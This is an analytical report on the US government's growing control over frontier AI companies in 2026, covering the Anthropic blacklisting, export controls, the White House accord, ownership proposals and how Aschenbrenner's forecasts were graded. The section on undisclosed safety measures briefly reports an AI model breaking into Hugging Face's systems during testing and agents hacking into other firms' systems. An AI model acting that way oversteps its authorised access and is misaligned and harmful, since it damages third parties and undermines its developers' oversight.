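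The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts in March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation that month and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The other designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchases. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to lift it in April, citing the war then under way, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one.

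The September ruling may outlast the dispute. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could together make Claude unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably exclude any AI company that tells it in advance what its model will not do. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review. By then, the Pentagon had stopped using its products.

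The dispute was over how the government could use Anthropic's product. Anthropic kept its model and its rules but lost a government customer. An order under the Defense Production Act to rebuild the model would have been much closer to federal command of research, but no such order has become public.

### Export controls and approved customers

Anthropic told officials in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Because attackers can use this skill as well as defenders, Anthropic first gave the model to a few partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. The aim was to let defenders repair their systems before attackers obtained an equally capable model. Until June, the companies decided who got early access.

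On June 2 Trump signed the order that invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most capable models. About ten days later the Commerce Department took a much harder line. It used export controls, which let the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had unveiled only days earlier (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were American.

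The restrictions were the most forceful federal step of 2026, and critics doubted that they were justified. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and said he found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. The order in which the government lifted the restrictions is also hard to explain. On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5, the more powerful model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, stayed offline until the government lifted the controls on both models at the end of the month.

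Also on June 26, OpenAI restricted its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use the model at first. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own risk threshold and that the company did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". No public legal order required OpenAI to comply. But Commerce had just forced its main rival to withdraw two products, and Sam Altman had discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days earlier, so "voluntary" does not adequately describe the decision.

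In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies are to find and fix software weaknesses. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. One person said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of those decisions. One person also said the government would in future have to explicitly approve the partners involved in restricted releases.

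A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the government does not approve releases and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company could send officials a list of partners, remove the names they object to and then announce the release without anyone formally approving it. The claims about Gold Eagle each came from a single anonymous source and concerned a program that had barely started.

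Other evidence supports CNBC's account. OpenAI had said publicly three weeks earlier that the administration was approving its customers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" program for companies that want early access to the most advanced models, and confusion about the program outside the administration. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) repeats CNBC's account, so it is not separate evidence. The unclear process is itself a problem, because a bank or power company left off the list would have to wait for a tool that its competitors were already using to repair their systems, with no obvious place to appeal.

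Controlling access to American models also helps less if foreign ones are nearly as good. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race". He thought the United States would fall behind if it burdened itself with rules that other countries ignored. Sacks had argued for leaving AI to the market in 2025, and he was now making the same argument against his former colleagues.

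### Undisclosed safety measures

Later in July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during testing, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to. Aschenbrenner had suggested that an AI breaking into computers by itself might be what finally alarmed Washington. The incident did have some effect, and on July 29 Sinkewicz (2026), in *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, reported that the administration was considering new controls.

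A week later, the White House was working with the companies on undisclosed safety measures, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". The companies were also proposing their own ideas to keep their federal contracts, so they had a commercial reason to cooperate.

It is unclear whether these measures belong to the unpublished testing framework that the White House finished that month or to a separate arrangement. Some secrecy is defensible, since details of how officials test for hacking ability could help someone get around the tests. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has promised anything difficult or has kept its promise.

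### The accord of September 29

By September, with the midterm elections five weeks away, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slower development would be good.

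On September 29 Trump met executives at the White House and signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six executives signed it with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", most of which Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes. Each company creates strong internal controls and hires an independent external auditor to check whether they work. A committee of its board reviews the reports of the internal and external auditors, so internal auditing is presumably the remaining layer. The companies also said they would work to stop their AI from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways.

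These steps resemble the way a public company checks its accounts. But accountants audit against a published standard, and executives who sign false accounts can go to prison. The AI companies agreed to have auditors check whether their AI works as its designers intended, so the designers decide what counts as success. The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also talked about appointing a board of about ten people to oversee the companies.

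The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. The accord mentions that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that anyone should put so much faith in self-policing. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

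Aschenbrenner had expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily". They did not merge in 2026, but they did make voluntary safety commitments, as they had in 2023.

### "Super Intelligence" and the Super Intelligence Force

A few hours before the White House published the accord, Trump signed an executive order giving AI a new official name. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits. According to ANI's *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026), the new term temporarily keeps the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set, which probably includes spam filters.

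The order gave Kratsios, the science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress to put into law. If Congress defined superintelligence as something beyond current systems, it might give agencies a goal that the order does not contain. The order does not require anyone to build anything, and it places no new duty on the companies.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by four officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump gave them the task of "coordinating the effort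 of the Federal Government" to keep the country in the lead. They also handle government dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers the Force would have. He also announced no budget for it. Its members are serving officials who can use the powers they already have. Ferguson's agency, for example, can investigate companies, and Michael's department can stop buying from them. But none of the four runs an AI research program that could become The Project. Leslie Groves had a budget and a construction schedule within weeks of taking charge of the Manhattan Project, and nothing published about the Force suggests that it has either.

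Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that he expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it had in finance, where banks worked out their risk models with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The comparison supports stronger regulation than he seemed to want, because bankers enter those discussions knowing that both regulators can punish them. He also said that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would expose the country to its adversaries. The China commission made the same argument for speed in 2024, but Clayton did not use it to ask for a federal AGI program.

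After Emil Michael joined the Force, he said he would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Companies had good reason to take him seriously, because Commerce had already shown in June that an export rule could take a model off the market. But "cooperate" could mean anything from sharing test results to dropping limits on military use.

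### The federal AI testing center

The government can judge a model only if it employs people who know how to test one. Many of those people work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 the department hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since.

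ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what Britain gives its equivalent. OpenAI plans to spend $10 million on compute roughly every half hour from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI has asked for more money for the center.

In about April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials to work under the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The Associated Press report, citing two former government officials who would not give their names, adds that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which fits the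 earlier account.

The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The public now sees neither the framework for testing AI systems nor the results. Federal car safety testers, by contrast, publish their crash results, so a buyer can notice if a dangerous car gets a good rating.

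### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the announcement. In their joint statement they named no algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards designed to resist quantum computers.

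Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to those standards. The US government had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

Governments have traditionally guarded advances in codebreaking closely. In 2026 two private companies made such advances on their own computers and apparently decided for themselves whom to tell and in what order. No legal order requiring them to tell the government first has become public. Their conduct suggests that voluntary cooperation can work well when a company agrees with officials about the danger, but it gives much less assurance about a company that disagrees or sees more profit in keeping such a discovery to itself.

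### Comparison with the soft nationalization forecast

Cheng and Katzke had forecast that federal control would grow through a changing mix of measures, or levers. The table compares the main federal steps of 2026 with their list of levers.

| Step, 2026 | Legal basis | What companies had to do | Voluntary? | Closest lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic, from February | Two purchasing laws; courts upheld one designation and rejected the other | Accept all lawful military uses or lose Pentagon work | No | Limits on use, but in reverse |
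| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export controls | Block foreign nationals | No | Limits on customers |
| Restricted release of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26 | None made public | Sell only to approved customers at first | Formally | Limits on customers |
| Gold Eagle, July | None made public for approving partners | Get approval for early partners, according to one person cited by CNBC | Disputed | Limits on customers |
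| Testing framework and undisclosed measures, August | The June order, for the framework | Offer models for early testing; the rest is unknown | Officially | Oversight, cybersecurity |
| White House accord, September 29 | None | Set up controls, audits and a board committee | Yes | Oversight, management |
| Michael's threat, autumn | Export controls, if he carries it out | Cooperate, in some unspecified way | No | Limits on customers |
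| Cryptography disclosure, by December 5 | None made public | Companies told the government first | Apparently | Research secrecy |

The renaming order, the creation of the Force and the changes at the testing center put no new duties on companies, but they could make it easier for the White House to direct later oversight.

The forecast largely matched the overall pattern, since several companies still compete and no single project has absorbed them. It was most accurate about limits on customers, as approval of individual customers falls about halfway between the mild and drastic forms that Cheng and Katzke described.

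Cheng and Katzke expected officials to restrict how people used powerful models, but in the Pentagon dispute officials wanted a company to remove restrictions. Other forms of federal control hardly changed. Companies still own or rent their compute, their researchers do not generally need security clearances, and proposals for federal shares in AI companies have not been adopted.

Federal pressure also did not rise steadily. The most drastic restriction came in June and lasted less than three weeks, and the September accord was much milder. This pattern weakens the case for a forecast of step-by-step control.

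### Creeping control or light self-regulation

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, described the June restrictions as government by appointees: "No law. No process. No oversight." On this view, the absence of formal rules makes officials more powerful, because a company can't show that it has met an unwritten standard. Officials also don't need to use a power often. After Commerce took Anthropic's models off the market, a request to OpenAI was enough. The export powers remain in place, the appeals court has upheld one of the Pentagon's designations, and Michael has said he is willing to use such tools again.

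The opposite view is that Washington has mostly left the companies to police themselves. Basu says the September accord made self-regulation the official response to the year's safety failures. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies comply, and the office best able to check has no permanent director. The companies also have influence over Washington. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

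The two views mostly concern different stages of a model's development. Officials intervened when a model was about to reach customers, and they sometimes had real control at that point. They left training to the companies, which still choose what to build, how large to make it and how to test it before release. People worried about favoritism in who gets a new model have good reason to see creeping control. But there has been very little control of any kind over the risk that an AI escapes its developers during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

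The word "creeping" may also suggest too much purpose. The same administration blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models because it considered them too dangerous, demanded fewer limits on the use of Claude in war, and praised the companies for policing themselves. These actions look more like several offices reacting to separate events than parts of a plan. Even if officials gained these powers without planning to, the powers would be just as useful to a later president who wanted to take control.

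### Federal influence on the six tests

| Test | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | American leadership and safer releases, with no federal program to build AGI | Fail |
| Money | Companies pay for the models | Fail |
| Command | Officials have delayed releases and approved customers, but do not direct research | Fail |
| Consolidation | Rival companies signed the same accord and went on competing | Fail |
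| Secrecy | Unpublished rules and test results, without general clearances for company researchers | Fail |
| Ownership of results | Companies own the models, while officials have sometimes decided who may use them | Unclear |

The strongest evidence of federal command over private AI development is the June directive, which stopped people from using two finished models but did not set Anthropic's next research priorities.

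Secrecy increased during 2026, mostly in the government's supervision of the research. A researcher without a clearance could still help train a frontier model, while members of Congress had to ask what federal testers had learned about it. The cryptography findings are the main exception so far, because the companies are withholding the science. If frontier models keep producing discoveries like that, officials will have a much stronger reason to require clearances for the research.

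The test for ownership of results also covers control of the system, so the June approvals nearly met it for two companies' newest models. That control was temporary, and the government could not use the models however it liked. In Anthropic's case, officials were deciding who could use Mythos 5 while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its own systems.

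## Public ownership of AI companies: proposals and legal limits

On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", making it a partner in the leading AI companies. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he added that he had spoken with "all of them" and that they would probably come to the White House the following week. He thought people would make money and like AI better as a result. He gave no percentage and did not explain how the public would get the shares.

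The idea seems to have come largely from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Altman first pitched it to Trump in early 2025, and that the recent talks were about companies handing over shares voluntarily. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, describes a version in which OpenAI would donate equity to a fund, which might pay its returns to American households.

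Other companies apparently knew less about it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* cites four people who said Trump's remarks had surprised some of the leading firms. Anthropic may have been one of them, because a month later PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the company and the White House had never discussed a stake.

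In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give 5% of its equity to a federal fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). On September 28, TIME asked Trump whether he would nationalize the AI companies, and he said no. Asked about taking shares in them, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December the government had not announced a stake in any frontier company or a fund to hold one.

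### The stake in Intel

Trump's model was the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, and by May 2026 the shares were worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). The $8.9 billion came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel, mostly under a 2022 law to support chip factories, and the administration made Intel issue shares in return. Trump likes to say that he got the shares for free. He has also said that he should have asked for more and that the government could sell its shares slowly, according to Malay Mail (2026).

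The terms gave the government little say over Intel. It got no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy up to 5% more at $20 a share, which it could use only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

Even without such a promise, a minority shareholder does not direct research. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive and staff decide what to work on. An owner of 10% can be outvoted when directors are elected. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, more than five times the stake Altman reportedly offered the government, and OpenAI continued to choose its own research and buy computing power from Microsoft's competitors.

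A "golden share" is a stronger instrument. The one the government took in U.S. Steel in 2025 lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Cato Institute count of about 20 private companies in which the administration holds ordinary shares, warrants or golden shares. A golden share in OpenAI might let a president block a sale or the release of a model, but it would not pass the command test, which requires more than a veto.

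Owning a stake in an AI company might influence the government more than it influences the company. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help that company grow. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, think that companies offer shares because they expect to get back more in favorable policy. OpenAI's 5% offer became public within a week of the administration restricting access to the company's newest model. That timing fits their suspicion, although Altman had been pitching the idea long before then.

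The Intel deal would also be hard to copy, because the government had grants to Intel that it could convert into shares, and OpenAI has nothing comparable. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies.

### A bill to take half

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a public fund that would own half of each of the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on June 2, would require the companies to pay a one-time 50% tax on their stock, in shares. An investor who owned 10% of a company before the tax would own 5% afterwards. The fund would have voting rights and board seats, and it would pay dividends to the public.

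In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders argues that AI was "not created out of thin air", because the companies trained it on data and language that other people had produced. He also fears that AI could come to act independently of people, with catastrophic results. He wants the government to be able to block company decisions that would harm Americans, so his bill is partly about safety, unlike Trump's remarks on the plane.

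With half the votes, the fund would usually be the largest shareholder by far and could probably choose many of the directors. Those directors could, in principle, tell OpenAI what to research, but they might well choose not to. After the 2009 rescue of General Motors, the US Treasury owned about 61% of the company and let the managers decide which cars to build.

Lichtenberg objects to public stakes in general, arguing that several of these companies lose enormous sums, so buying into them would be "a bailout in a blazer". xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, though Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter. The objection is weaker against the Sanders bill, under which the public would pay nothing for its shares. Congress had not passed the bill by December.

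### The arguments over nationalization

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, went further than the senator. He called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He noted that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that another employee had quit because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. People outside the companies cannot check such claims, so they can only guess whether the companies are building something deadly or exaggerating to sell shares. Ackerman counts both possibilities against the present owners. He also expects AI to destroy a great many office jobs.

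Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act as leverage.

The obvious objection is that a takeover in 2026 would have handed AI to the administration that had just punished Anthropic over its limits on military use, when Ackerman himself complains that AI is embedding itself in the security state. He answers that this is a question of sovereignty, which the people must win. Presumably he means that voters can replace a government but not Sam Altman. That is true, but elections come every few years, and Ackerman considers the matter urgent because something terrible might happen soon.

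Adam Thierer argued against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, from "soft" nationalization, which consists of equity stakes and profit-sharing. Cheng and Katzke had used "soft nationalization" more broadly, for any gradual growth of federal control. Thierer's main argument is that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, and competing firms find out by trying many of them. A government that owned the companies would choose which firms to support and which methods to pursue for political reasons. He also fears for free speech, and he prefers to address concerns about AI through broad taxes and general regulation.

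This argument is persuasive against a full takeover but weaker against a passive 5% stake in each of several rivals. Officials holding such stakes would not need to pick a method or a winner, though they might be tempted to protect those firms from newcomers. The argument also doesn't really resolve Ackerman's concern, because competition is good at revealing what customers will pay for, and the danger he describes would fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

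David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blamed the companies themselves in a June 5 post. He argued that their chief executives had advertised AI's enormous risks without explaining its benefits, and said he could almost support Senator Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax". Ackerman's essay partly supports him, since much of its most frightening material comes from people who work or worked at AI companies. Companies take a particular risk when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, because no private American firm may possess a finished nuclear weapon, and anyone who accepts the comparison will wonder why AI should be different. Sacks's point explains why nationalization is popular, but it does not show that the warnings are false. If they are true, companies that kept quiet to avoid a takeover would be behaving much worse.

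Sacks opposed nationalization because he thought a government AI could rewrite history, watch everyone and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, also invoked Orwell when he criticized Trump's ownership plan (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan*). But a government can buy such a system from a private company, so private ownership protects people only if the company is able to refuse. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggests that refusing is expensive.

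The left was also divided over nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that the public had in effect built AI and should own it, particularly if taxpayers end up rescuing the industry. Jacobin then published a reply, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which held that employers want AI to make labor cheaper and that a change of owner would not alter this.

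Some executives took the prospect seriously. Alex Karp of Palantir said he had been warning other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". He thought companies were provoking it by boasting that AI had let them fire people. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman as saying it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". But Futurism reports that he did not think nationalization was likely on the current course.

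### The steel seizure of 1952

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* would be a legal obstacle for a president who wanted to take over an AI company by decree. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills for the government. In June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The majority held that a president's power to seize property had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947.

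The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman points to, now lets the government put its own orders first but does not let it take ownership of a company. The original 1950 act did let the government requisition some property, with payment, but Truman did not follow its procedure when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and Congress let that part of the law lapse in 1953.

The steel ruling restrains presidents more than it restrains the government as a whole. Congress could authorize a takeover by law, or a company could agree to one under pressure, in which case there might be no one to challenge it in court. Speed also matters more than it did with steel. Truman held the mills for about eight weeks before the Court ruled, and the owners then got them back intact. In that time, officials holding an AI company could copy its models' weights, and a court order to return the company would not erase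 the copies.

### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts normally measure this by market value. A reader of Ackerman's first essay pointed out to him that France had paid heavily for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. To pay the owners nothing, the US government would need a constitutional amendment or a very unusual court ruling.

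Stan's June 2026 article put OpenAI's value at $850 billion. At that price, buying the whole company would have cost about 94% of the roughly $901 billion that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 allowed for national defense. Half the company would have cost $425 billion, and the 5% that Altman reportedly offered as a gift was worth about $42.5 billion.

The actual cost would probably be higher. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth more than $1 trillion after going public, and owners would argue for the higher figure. A new owner would also take on OpenAI's enormous purchase commitments. The same article valued a half stake in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, so buying all seven outright would cost roughly $5 trillion, or five and a half years of defense spending.

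Senator Sanders avoids having the government pay for the shares by calling his measure a tax, which the Examiner considers a euphemism for confiscation. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. However, the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and lawyers disagree about whether a tax on owning shares is one. If it is, the Treasury would have to pay $425 billion for the half of OpenAI that it would otherwise get for nothing.

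Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed waiting for a market crash before nationalizing the companies. Owners of a failing company will accept terms that they would fight in court in a good year. In 2008 the insurer AIG gave the government almost 80% of its shares in return for a rescue loan. OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal guarantee in 2025, and the government could require shares as a condition of any future guarantee, without seizing them. This looks like the easiest legal route to public ownership, but it depends on the companies getting into trouble. In the 2024 forecasts, the government stepped in because AI was succeeding.

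### Researchers can leave

With a statute and enough money, the government could acquire an AI company's contracts, models and any chips it owns, but it could not force the staff to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, courts do not order people to keep working for an employer, and California, where most of the leading companies are based, refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements. When OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft.

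A government that took over OpenAI alone could face the same threat of researchers leaving for Anthropic, Google or Meta. Taking over all four companies at once would leave researchers fewer places to go but would cost trillions of dollars. Federal salaries would give them more reason to leave, since leading researchers earn many times what a civil servant can. The wartime arrangement, in which a private contractor runs a government-owned plant, would avoid federal pay limits.

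The government could forbid departing staff from revealing classified work. It could also keep running the models it had taken, but without people to improve them, they would soon fall behind competitors' models in the US or China. Aschenbrenner had expected researchers on a government project to accept restrictions on leaving, much as physicists accepted life at Los Alamos. But those physicists were working during a war with Germany, and most believed in the work. AI researchers would have much less goodwill toward a takeover meant to redistribute the value of their own shares.

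### Sharing wealth was the main motive

The table applies the six tests to the main ideas of 2026, and to a full takeover for comparison.

| Test | A 5% federal stake | Senator Sanders's bill | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fail | Fail | Depends on the government's purpose |
| Money | Fail | Fail; companies still raise their own | Probably pass |
| Command | Fail | Unclear; the fund gets votes and board seats | Pass |
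| Consolidation | Fail | Fail; one fund owns half of several rivals | Depends on whether officials merge the companies |
| Secrecy | Fail | Fail | Depends on the rules for staff |
| Ownership of results | Fail | In part | Pass |

Trump and Altman mostly talked about sharing AI's profits with the public. Senator Sanders gave profits and control roughly equal weight, and Ackerman cared most about danger and power. None of the four relied on the main reason behind Aschenbrenner's forecast, which was that China would steal the models unless the government protected them. Trump mentioned China on the plane, but only to say that the United States was ahead and that public shares would help people like the industry that kept it there.

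The proposals for public ownership agree most closely with the 2024 forecasts on safety. Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both thought AI too dangerous for a few companies to control, but Aschenbrenner wanted the government to build superintelligence first, while Ackerman saw AI as a weapon to be taken from its owners. Cheng and Katzke were more accurate about the form of federal intervention than about the motive. They had listed minority stakes and profit limits among the possible levers of federal control, but they expected alarm about national security to prompt their use.

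A government's motive for holding shares affects what it would do with them. A government worried about theft would restrict who could work on the models and might keep the best ones from the public, while one that holds shares to pay dividends wants the companies to sell as much AI as they can.

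## How the forecasts have been graded, and why events differed

Several people graded Aschenbrenner's forecasts during 2026 and reached fairly similar verdicts. They think he did well on computing power and spending. None found anything that amounts to The Project, but the graders who considered that forecast did not call it wrong, because his deadline runs to the end of 2028.

### The published gradings

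In March 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing AI risk and other causes, posted an evaluation of *Situational Awareness* done mostly by AI. The contributor asked Anthropic's Claude to compare the paper's main claims with the latest evidence, and had Google's Gemini look for faults in two rounds. The clearest miss was AI revenue, which Aschenbrenner had expected to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The most generous estimate was about $60 billion. One reader thought that being off by less than a factor of two, with some months still to go, was not bad. Another saw no sign of the arms race with China that is supposed to push Washington into The Project, and complained that the evaluation had neglected the subject. The contributor then added a section on China.

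A different contributor posted a scorecard of eight predictions in mid-2026, two years after the essays came out, and stated what evidence would change each grade. The contributor graded the predictions about AI abilities, computing power and spending as on track, with spending ahead of the forecast. AGI by 2027 and The Project were graded "open". The contributor noted that national security agencies were getting more involved in AI, but that no project existed and the deadline had not passed. Two predictions about what happens after AGI were too early to grade. Claude did much of the research for this scorecard as well, so the two evaluations are less independent than they look.

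The scorecard marked only one prediction wrong, the prediction that open models would fade as companies kept their best methods secret. Its author put the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the leading American ones. If a rival can download a model nearly as good a few months later, moving The Project's researchers to a secure site would gain little more than those months. A reader replied that the gap was still large and that investors plainly valued secrecy. A few months could also matter a great deal to a government if AI were improving itself as fast as Aschenbrenner expected.

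Dubach used evidence up to May 21, 2026, and separated the technology forecasts from the political ones. Most of the technology forecasts had come true or were on course. For example, when Aschenbrenner wrote, the best model scored about 60% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. By May 2026 the top score was above 94%.

On politics, Dubach found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no alliance of democracies building AGI together. Some policies went the other way. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies there and in Saudi Arabia. A month later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China if the government got 25% of the revenue.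 Dubach still calls the political verdict provisional, partly because the Genesis Mission could become something closer to The Project by 2028.

Dubach attributes the split to Aschenbrenner's use of a single timeline, which works well for steady trends, such as spending on chips, but badly for anything that depends on elections and alliances. This explanation has some merit, but some technical forecasts also did badly. The scorecard's one outright miss was about how quickly technical methods spread. Dubach also thinks the claim that aged worst was Aschenbrenner's optimism about making AI behave as its designers intend, which is a technical question.

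Aschenbrenner's reputation had grown by November 2026, despite a bad summer for his fund. Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), credited him with predicting the scale of AI spending, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and models that beat people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Witt did not include the Project among these successful predictions. Aschenbrenner's fund lost about $35 billion in July but was still up 88.5% for the year, according to Varun. Most of that success came from forecasts about data centers and software. Dubach thinks a bet on the government consolidating the industry would not have paid.

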